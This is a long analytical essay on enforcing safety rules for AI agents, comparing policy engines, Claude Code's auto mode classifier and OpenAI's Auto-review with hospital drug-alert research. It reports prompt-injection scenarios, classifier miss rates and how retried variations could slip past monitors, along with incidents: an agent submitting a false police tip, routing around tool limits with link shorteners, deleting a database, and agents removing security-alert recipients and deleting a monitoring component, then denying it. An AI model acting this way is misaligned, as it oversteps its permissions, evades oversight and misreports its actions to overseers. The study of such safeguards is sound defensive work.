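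Their main example is an agent that has to summarise a vendor's document containing a hidden instruction to send internal data to a stranger. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to send an email. FORGE keeps a graph of which events may have influenced later ones, and one rule denies any external message that depends on both untrusted text and confidential data. An email that depends only on public information can go ahead. The dependence carries through each step, so the rule still applies if the agent first copies the data into a note.

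If one rule allows an action and another denies it, the denial wins. If no rule applies, FORGE uses a default the operator has chosen. For the branch deletion, a company could write a rule that denies any command to delete a remote branch unless the record contains the user's approval.

Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare FORGE with information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it may go. Attack success rates were similarly low under both, but agents completed substantially more tasks with FORGE.

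FORGE can guarantee only that the agent follows the rules as written, and only if it intercepts every relevant action and has accurate information about it. It can also apply the rules correctly and still block harmless work. Because the graph records what may have influenced an action, FORGE could block an unrelated email if the agent had read both a vendor's document and a confidential file early in the session.

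Many companies write their rules into the agent's prompt. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because a rule in a prompt is only a request. One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Ordinary access control would have prevented this, however the agent interpreted its instructions, because the agent would never have had permission to delete the database.

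Baracaldo accepts using prompts to guide an agent, as long as nobody mistakes the guidance for enforcement. Wherever a policy is concrete enough, Baracaldo recommends enforcing it with a deterministic mechanism. A list of forbidden words is concrete enough, but a ban on hateful speech needs a trained classifier, which will make mistakes. Binding that classifier's flags to a denial ensures that they have an effect, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

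Even traditional access control has exceptions. Baracaldo mentions hospital "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open the chart of another doctor's patient because denying access could be fatal. Policies can also conflict. For example, one might forbid an agent to send email while another requires it to alert an emergency contact if a user is in danger. In a system like FORGE, where denials take precedence, the ban would block the alert unless it included an exception.

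### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Its assignment was to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, the police website marked the tip as spam and did not forward it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, ten weeks after the model submitted it.

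Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups Claude's unintended actions into four kinds. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around a token or fee that protected data, and used link shorteners to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

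The instructions for the July test illustrate Baracaldo's point about prompts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give personal data or make destructive submissions. It had not ruled out submitting forms. A block on all form submissions would have stopped the tip without any need to judge its content. Turning Anthropic's existing instructions into hard rules would have stopped it only if the monitor classed the tip as destructive.

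Binding flags to denials would have helped only if a monitor had flagged the tip in July. Neither Anthropic's summary of the incidents nor the Associated Press story mentions a flag at the time. The ten-week delay suggests that there was none, as does Anthropic's decision to turn off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). If no monitor flagged the tip, p_d was zero for that action.

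In some of the other incidents, Claude found a way around an existing barrier, as it did with the link shorteners. A company that blocks one route therefore also needs to monitor the alternatives.

### Flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic's earlier security incidents, in which models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems, also suggest gaps in detection. In August, Anthropic said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it only after finding a set of transcripts in August that its first search had missed.

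Anthropic's training of its models provides a clearer example of flags that stopped nothing. A model in training practises on many tasks, called environments, and earns rewards for completing them. Some environments are faulty and let the model earn the reward by cheating, which can teach it to misbehave elsewhere. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, and people decided what to do about them. By spring 2026, problems were appearing faster than Anthropic could fix them or filter them out. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

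In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments and let each one back in only after someone had fixed it. This was close to binding every flag to a denial, and it suited the problem because a wrong flag delayed the use of one environment, while a missed fault could affect the behaviour of a model that many people would use. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

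The same policy would be unworkable for monitors whose flags only select cases for a closer look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for further cases of unauthorised access. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. If each flag from the first scan had stopped a run, Anthropic would have interrupted about 2.3 million runs for every serious incident. When review has several stages, only the final verdict could plausibly trigger an automatic denial, and it may arrive too late to stop the action.

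## The case for denying with a reason and letting the agent continue

When Wang's software enforced a flag, it ended the whole run, so stopping an attack also stopped the user's task. Anthropic and OpenAI chose a milder response for their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Their software refuses only the flagged action, gives the agent a reason, and lets it continue. It calls in a person only after repeated denials.

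The argument for denying an action with a reason and letting the agent continue is that wrong flags disrupt the work less. During an overnight job, a wrong flag may delay the agent by only a minute, whereas termination or an unanswered approval prompt could waste the night. The developer can therefore use a more sensitive monitor. All this depends on the agent then finding a route that is really safer, not just one the monitor fails to detect.

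### How Claude Code's auto mode checks an action

In auto mode, a second model approves or denies Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Anthropic described the design in March 2026 as a middle way between asking the user about every action and asking about none. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or the company has chosen otherwise.

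An action goes through up to three checks, and most actions never reach the last one:

1. Claude Code compares the action with written rules, in which the user or the company lists what to allow, deny or ask about. With a few exceptions, a match settles the question.
2. If no rule matches, Claude Code allows actions that only read, and most edits inside the project folder, where version control lets the user inspect the changes later.
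3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python". Users write such rules to avoid permission prompts, but if the rules stayed active, the classifier would never check the commands that can do the most damage.

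Anthropic's classifier begins with a fast filter that is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The filter answers yes or no in a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs. Only the flagged minority of actions go to a second stage, where the classifier reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

The classifier's instructions are to judge a command by its effect, not its wording. If the agent writes a script and runs it, the classifier has to consider what the script does. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. Auto mode would deny the deletion because the job might belong to someone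 else.

After a denial, the agent receives a message in place of the command's output, telling it to find a safer approach and not to work around the refusal. For example, one of auto mode's newer rules denies a forced deletion of a whole folder if the command identifies the folder only by a variable whose value the classifier can't determine. If the agent reissues the command with the full path written out, that reason for denial no longer applies. The retry gives the monitor the information it was missing, which neither a warning nor a final denial would have done.

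In most sessions, the reason given for a denial is only the name of the matching rule, such as "[Data Exfiltration]". The agent then has to work out what was wrong with the command.

### What the classifier does not receive

Claude Code removes the agent's own messages from the transcript before the classifier reads it. Otherwise the agent could persuade the classifier to allow an action it should deny, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. Claude Code also removes tool results, because an attacker's instructions usually arrive in a file or web page. If the agent opens a file containing instructions to send its passwords to a strange address, the classifier never reads the file, but it can still reject the attempt to send them.

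This leaves the classifier without some of the facts it needs. When the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

When Anthropic tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to the classifier's input, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's account biased its decisions. With only the tool calls as input, the classifier had the fewest misses but denied actions the user had plainly requested.

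Anthropic has since restored some of the missing context from sources that are harder to manipulate. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks whether the project contains any and passes the answer to the classifier. Before code leaves the machine, it checks whether the destination is public or private. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) attributes most of that improvement to additions like these checks. Anthropic had never had access to some of the second-round attacks, so it had not simply patched the examples it knew.

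### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic measured the original version, which ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions.

| Error | Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions denied | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed | 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

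The reasoning stage reviews only the actions the filter has flagged, so it can reduce false positives but can't catch anything the filter missed, and it can add misses by clearing actions that were correctly flagged. On these figures, it cleared about 95% of the false flags and about 11% of the correct flags on real overeager actions.

The 17% comes from the most realistic test of the classifier's misses, but it is uncertain. The classifier missed nine of 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the fast filter on this same set, which may make the result look better than it would on new cases. By November the default classifier was a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5,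 with a much longer list of rules, and the March figures may no longer describe it well.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it took a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force push, which overwrites the history of the code on the server. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of something similar as approval for the new action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

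### Soft and hard deny rules

A user can override a soft deny rule by asking for the exact action, and a written exception can also allow it. A hard deny rule has no exceptions, even if the user consents. Anthropic gives force-pushing as an example of an action that a soft rule blocks. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. The built-in hard rule blocks sending data to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

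Under a hard rule, the classifier no longer has to determine what the user agreed to, which is the judgment it most often got wrong in March. But a hard rule also leaves the user no remedy when a denial is mistaken. Hard rules therefore suit actions that almost nobody needs an agent to perform, and are a poor choice for actions that programmers sometimes need, such as a force push.

Even a hard rule is written in ordinary language and interpreted by a model, so the model can fail to apply it to an action it covers. For commands that must never run, Anthropic points companies to a separate list of deny rules, which ordinary software matches before the classifier runs. A developer's personal exception can override a company's soft rules, but not its hard rules.

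Users can also set restrictions in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", auto mode denies pushes until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent decides that the reason for it no longer applies. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and if it drops the message containing the ban, auto mode stops enforcing it.

The default rules also change over time. In March they treated a push straight to a project's main branch as a way of avoiding review. By November auto mode allowed these pushes in the repository where the agent was working, though it still denied force pushes. This demotion went from denial all the way to permission.

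### Where auto mode only warns

Auto mode responds to some suspicious content with a warning instead of a denial. If a web page or file seems to contain planted instructions, a probe adds a warning before the agent reads it, to treat the content with suspicion and return to what the user asked for. When a subagent, a helper that handles part of the main agent's job, returns its work, the classifier reviews what it did. If something looks wrong, Claude Code still delivers the subagent's report, but with a security warning at the top.

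Denying the agent access to content or to a subagent's report would achieve less than denying a command. An article about prompt injection can easily look like an attack, so a denial would keep the agent from reading harmless material. A subagent's actions have already run, each under the same rules as the main agent's, so discarding its report would undo none of them and would leave the main agent unaware of what had changed. In both cases, a wrong warning does little harm. Ignoring a warning may also do no harm, because any risky command that follows still has to get past the classifier.

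Most edits inside the project folder skip that later check by the classifier, so an agent that ignored the warning could write an attacker's flaw into the source code without any model reviewing the edit. Anthropic relies on people to find such changes through version control, and on further checks of what the agent commits or pushes.

The classifier can deny a task outright when the main agent first hands it to a subagent. Nothing has run yet, and this is also the best time to compare the task with the user's request. Inside the subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never wanted would look fully authorised.

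### When the denials keep coming

Agents often look for a second route when the first one fails. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied this, and Claude asked the user what to do. A denial can also prompt an agent to look for another route, so both companies word their denials differently from ordinary errors and limit how many denials an agent can receive.

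Claude Code pauses auto mode after three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, and goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the pending action, auto mode resumes. The first limit catches an agent that is stuck on one forbidden step, and the second catches an agent that mixes forbidden steps with permitted ones. If false positives were spread evenly, an agent would collect twenty of them after about 235 checked actions with the fast filter alone, and after about 5,000 with the reasoning stage added, which makes the limit practical for long jobs.

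In practice, though, false denials tend to cluster. If a company keeps its files in a storage service that the classifier doesn't recognize, the classifier may deny every attempt to use it, and a harmless session can reach the limit on the agent's third try. Anthropic says that repeated denials usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, and recommends listing the trusted systems.

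An unattended run may have nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to the current documentation, the denied action still doesn't run, but the agent now keeps working. This saves jobs that hit a few false positives, but it also lets a determined or hijacked agent keep trying variations. If each variation had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 43% after three tries and about 84% after ten. A classifier that blocks one variation will usually block the others too, so the true figures are probably lower, but they still rise with every try.

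When the classifier returns no usable verdict, auto mode denies the action, unlike Claude Code's hooks when they crash.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit one chosen folder and run local commands, but can't reach the internet. It has to ask the user for permission to do anything outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead, without changing the sandbox itself.

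*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied 7. After four of those denials, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three questions.

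Seven denials are too few to estimate a recovery rate, but Trębacz and colleagues also report that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it received across the internal deployment. They don't separate correct denials from mistaken ones. Evidence that denying with a reason makes the agent safer would have to come from recovery after correct denials, because recovery after a mistaken denial shows only that the mistake did little to disrupt the agent's work.

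OpenAI gives its reviewer much of what Anthropic withholds. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and the relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, but it can't change anything. Such a reviewer could confirm that job "abc123" came from a real query. But it also reads text that an attacker or the agent may have written to persuade it. In OpenAI's own tests, people and AI systems playing the attacker misled the reviewer into approving commands.

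Trębacz and colleagues measured recall mainly on artificial cases:

- The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations.
- It denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from planted instructions, counting three types of attack. With destructive deletions and data tampering included, recall fell to 90.2%. OpenAI's researchers often agreed with the reviewer that the additional misses were not serious enough to deny.
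- On the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, it caught 96.1% of runs. It needed to reject only one action in a run for the run to count, which is easier than catching each harmful action.

These results look better than Anthropic's 17% miss rate, but that rate came from real sessions. On artificial data leaks, Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7%, similar to OpenAI's figures. To measure false positives, Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on requests that users had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The remaining 0.9% is an imperfect measure, because some users had probably approved things they shouldn't have.

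When the reviewer denies an action, the Codex agent receives an explanation and an order not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It may continue only with a "materially safer alternative", and otherwise has to ask the user. Codex stops working on the user's latest message after three denials in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews. Any other outcome resets the count of consecutive denials, so the second limit covers an agent that alternates between acceptable and unacceptable requests. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer checks the retry too, and may still deny it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

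### Two experiments on denial with feedback

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same response by comparing results with and without the guardrail. The guardrail checked each tool call before it ran and returned feedback if something was wrong, such as a missing customer number. The agent could retry twice. If the call still failed the check, the software blocked it for good and alerted a person. With the guardrail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 30 of the 151 tasks it had failed without it, and failed 2 of the 429 it had completed.

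That is a good trade-off, but the mistakes were mostly clumsy tool use rather than harmful acts. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells a platform for agents. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, helped to write the tasks, powered the guardrail and graded the results, so the grades may be biased towards corrections like its own. Still, the guardrail improved the scores of all six models more than safety instructions in the prompt did. It added between 2.8 and 7.7 points, while the instructions changed scores by between −0.3 and +5.5 points.

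Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested for actual harm in *OSGuard* and found that the benefit nearly disappeared. They modified the environments of ordinary computer tasks so that the easy way of doing them caused damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the browser also holds other history that the agent should leave alone. The guardrail, running on Gemini 3 Pro, could deny an action, explain why and allow two more attempts. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

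| Outcome of the 45 tasks | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed with damage | 17 | 15 |
| Stopped after two failed retries | – | 2 |

The feedback turned one damaging run into a safe one. The guardrail also stopped one damaging run and one run that had gone well before. The other 15 damaging runs still ended in damage, probably because the guardrail didn't recognise the danger. In a separate test on single actions, the same model did well overall but much worse on actions from these altered tasks. Both models are now several generations old, and the test had only 45 tasks.

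### Auto mode against manual approval

For most users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is an approval prompt, and in August Anthropic published a comparison of the two in real use. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, and that the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

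These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. An attempt that auto mode denied may look suspicious enough to get the session flagged even though no harm followed, which would enlarge the auto mode group and lower its percentage. Suppose that, out of equal numbers of sessions, Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 2,625 in auto mode. Each group would contain 63 harmful sessions, so auto mode would not have reduced the number. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on live systems, where mistakes do more damage. A controlled study with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. In that study, auto mode caught far more planted dangerous commands than the testers did.

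Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to run a test of planted instructions. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded when the same agent ran with its permission checks off. The models themselves resisted almost all the attacks, so auto mode had little left to prevent.

The same test is more informative about Codex. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. Auto-review runs together with the sandbox, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the reviewer. OpenAI had also released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the result.

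OpenAI has also pointed to real accidents. In July, after reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that this happened most often in full access mode without the sandbox or Auto-review. Typically, the model mistakenly deleted the user's home folder instead of a temporary one. Sottiaux gave no rates, so his statement doesn't show how much safer the other settings are.

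### Misses and blind spots

This evidence has an obvious weakness because the two companies produced most of it about their own products. Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs are outsiders, but they worked with Anthropic, which published the results. In August 2026 a researcher published an attack that got past auto mode.

Anthropic says that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still advises people to review important changes to live systems. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but concedes that it is arguably a step back for those who had carefully read every prompt. OpenAI also warns that Auto-review is not a deterministic guarantee, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists blocking safeguards as one layer alongside model training, sandboxing and monitoring.

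Auto-review examines only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't prevent harm that Codex does inside. Trębacz and colleagues also say that it shouldn't count as protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless. Anthropic is a little more hopeful, because its classifier judges actions and never reads the agent's reasoning, so it would still deny a deceptive model's action if the action itself broke a rule.

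EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own agents interfered with monitoring in October 2026. One agent, told not to send Slack messages, removed the recipients of automated security alerts. Another deleted a monitoring component while adapting some code and then denied doing so. Nothing stopped either run automatically, and OpenAI has not established why the agents did this. Its staff must now use Auto-review whenever they use Codex, and the reviewer denies attempts to switch off this monitoring.

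## The case for warning and leaving the decision to the recipient

In Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review, a model decides whether a flagged action runs. For some flags, it may be better to warn the agent or the user and let them decide, even when the rule behind the flag has a long record. The recipient may have facts that the monitor lacks, and a denial at the wrong moment can itself do damage. Strict blocks also give users a reason to switch the safeguard off. An overridden warning leaves evidence about whether the rule was right.

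Hospitals have tested these arguments more thoroughly than AI companies have. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software checks the order and may show an alert. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* quotes definitions from a 2018 review of such alerts by Yale University researchers. A soft stop lets the doctor continue after giving a reason, while a hard stop prevents the order or requires a third party to override it.

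### Facts that the monitor lacks

An alert can be correct under its rule even when the right decision is to go ahead. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two Saudi hospitals where every drug alert was a soft stop that could be overridden. A doctor prescribing 9 milligrams of warfarin, for example, had to combine tablets of different strengths, which the software could flag as duplicates.

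Two pharmacists checked 307 alerts that doctors had overridden. They judged that 246 of the 307 had appeared when they should, and that doctors were right to override 244 of the 307. At least 183 alerts, or 60% of the sample, must therefore meet both conditions. In each of those cases, a hard stop would have blocked an appropriate order even though the alert's rule worked as written. The sample gave rare alerts far more weight than they have in daily practice, so the 60% doesn't apply to hospital alerts in general.

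However, doctors are not always the better judges. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Doctors often explained their overrides by saying that the patient had tolerated the drug before or that they would monitor the patient. The share of overrides that assessors considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and from 0% to 95% for drug interactions. In the Saudi hospitals, doctors were right to override only 16 of 37 alerts of one type about drug allergies, where a mistake can cause anaphylactic shock.

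A coding agent can also know more than its monitor. For example, an agent about to cancel job "abc123" may have looked up the job's owner, but Claude Code withholds that information from its classifier. If the monitor only warned that the user had never named this job, the agent could act on what it found. But if the agent has also read an untrusted web page, it is safer to send the warning to the user.

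### Stopping a procedure halfway

Suppose an agent renames a column in a live database and then has to install new code that uses the new name. If a monitor allows the first step and denies the second, the old code looks for a column that no longer exists and the website fails. It would have been safe to complete both steps or neither.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes software that checks the order of an agent's steps. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that blocking a call that has already had a side effect, or ending a run partway through a transaction, can leave a system in an inconsistent state. They didn't measure this damage, because their agents used artificial arithmetic tools and an abandoned run broke nothing. Even so, six of their seven models followed the rules better when repeating a blocked call let it through than when repeated violations ended the run.

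This argument supports timing denials carefully, and only sometimes replacing them with warnings. A monitor could check the whole plan before the first change, when a refusal would do little harm. It could also deny the second step and let the agent change the column name back. A warning is better only if nobody can reverse the earlier steps and a half-finished job is worse than a finished one. A denial is still better when an agent is sending customer records to a stranger in batches, because stopping halfway is clearly better than letting it finish.

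For some rules, there is no single action to deny. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a rule that an agent must eventually close every file it opens. The agent doesn't break this rule until the run ends with a file still open, so their software checks for violations only after the run. A reminder during the run would at least reach the agent while it could still close the file.

### A hospital trial of a nearly hard stop

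Warfarin prevents blood clots, but patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists called clinicians who prescribed the two together, yet some kept prescribing the combination. Brian Strom and his colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial of a blocking alert. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*.

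Starting in August 2006, the researchers assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to either the new alert or the existing phone calls. The alert blocked the order and displayed an explanation of the interaction. A clinician who urgently needed the antibiotic could call the pharmacy or enter that the drug was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The alert was therefore similar to a recoverable denial for an AI agent.

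| | Blocking alert | Phone calls only |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that triggered the alert, or would have | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (13.5%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinicians, the odds of reordering the drug were 88% lower with the alert. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although a difference remained at the end. The ten-minute limit probably favoured the alert, because the alert appeared immediately and a pharmacist might take longer to call. The outcome measure also counted a case as a success if the patient needed the drug and did not get it.

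In the alert group, four of the 52 patients involved in alerts had necessary treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient never received the antibiotic meant to prevent infection. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. In the records, the researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

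The university's ethics board was at first so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether the researchers could withhold it from the control group. The board stopped the trial about a month early because of the four cases.

The trial shows that a denial can interrupt necessary treatment even when the danger is real, the message includes a reason, and there is a way to override the denial. It doesn't show that a warning would have been better, because neither group received an on-screen warning they could dismiss. The researchers also did not review how many patients bled after receiving both drugs. Strom and Schinnar conclude that it is unclear whether the benefits of the alert outweighed its harms.

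Strom still supported hard stops in some cases. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, he said hospitals should use them "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

### Results that favour hard stops

The Yale review, which covered 32 articles, is more favourable to blocking. According to TechTarget, four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and hard stops worked better in three. The fourth, on renewing orders for patient restraints, found no difference. But none of the studies compared how often patients suffered adverse events under the two kinds of alert. The evidence that hard stops change what doctors order is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make patients safer.

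One of the clearest successes for blocking involved repeated laboratory tests. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital system in which doctors had to phone the laboratory before they could duplicate any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned to override only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital system avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the time doctors spent on the phone. Some doctors may have given up on a test their patient needed because calling was a nuisance. Still, a patient can usually wait more safely for a repeat test than for warfarin, so a wrong denial did less harm here than in Strom's trial.

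*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported that computerised alerts improved prescribing. All four studies of passive alerts, which need no response from the doctor, reported an improvement, so an alert can help without blocking anything. Few of the studies reported what happened to patients, though seven of those that did found a benefit.

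Most of the 69 studies failed the reviewers' quality criteria. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Bell and colleagues also grouped soft and hard stops together as "interruptive", so their totals don't show which of the two works better.

### Users who switch the safeguard off

A check that blocks actions protects nobody once the user has turned it off, which Trębacz and colleagues give as a reason for building Auto-review. When Codex repeatedly requested permission for mundane actions, some users switched to full access, which removes the sandbox's restrictions. Others wrote approval rules that were much too broad. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", and one had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks off.

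*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some users had turned on "YOLO mode", which allows everything, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports don't show how much work people do in that mode without trouble, so we can't tell from them how much riskier it is.

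Users can also weaken a safeguard without switching it off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what the agent may do. A user who picks this option to get past a prompt may forget that the permission still applies a month later in a different project.

Hospital staff found ways around hard stops too. Three of the ten studies of user experience in the Yale review reported poor acceptance. At one hospital, a note template would not let doctors continue until they had recorded the purpose of a patient's chemotherapy. Some doctors stopped using the template, and the hospital recorded the purpose no more often than before. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff entered false data to stay below the alert threshold, which would also corrupt records that others rely on.

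A little arithmetic shows how many people would have to switch off a denial before a warning worked better. Suppose a monitor has recall r, and that users who have switched off its denials account for a share q of the harmful actions. The denials then prevent r × (1 − q) of all harmful actions. If nobody switches off the warnings, and their heed rate is h, they prevent r × h. The warning therefore does better when

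h > 1 − q

At a hypothetical heed rate of 60%, that happens once the users who have switched off the denials account for more than 40% of the harmful actions. Switching off one annoying rule may also switch off every other check, as it does in full access mode, which makes the loss larger. Companies can reduce q by locking the setting, but a company that sells a coding tool to individual programmers usually leaves the choice to them.

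OpenAI's evidence is mainly about approval prompts, though, which are one way of leaving the decision to the user. Auto-review removes most prompts but still issues denials. Users seem to object mostly to being interrupted, so a rare denial that the agent can work around may drive away fewer of them than frequent warnings that require a click.

Some users supervise an agent instead of approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than others, but also interrupted the agent more often. They still make decisions about the agent's work, but choose when to step in. Supervision can't protect them from a harmful command that finishes before they notice it.

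### What overrides reveal about a rule

When someone overrides a warning and gives a reason, the people who maintain the rule behind it can learn that the rule is wrong. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes two American health systems that collected 623,270 override comments. One alert told anaesthetists that a patient awaiting heart surgery had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart. An anaesthetist overrode it and commented that the patient "already received beta blocker". The maintainers discovered that their list of beta blockers lacked one called carvedilol. After they added it, the alert appeared 97% less often.

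Another error at one of these health systems shows why it is better to discover a mistake in a warning than in a hard stop. While preparing a screenshot, staff changed an alert about a rare drug interaction so that it would appear for every adult patient, and then accidentally released that version. Users complained within minutes through a feedback link on the alert, and the team corrected the mistake in four hours. By then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. A hard stop could have delayed care in any of them.

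Maintainers can find faulty rules without reading every override comment. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and Ray (2019) found that the number of comments on a rule did not predict whether it was broken, but strongly negative comments were associated with errors. Override comments revealed faults in 26% of all active rules in the system they studied.

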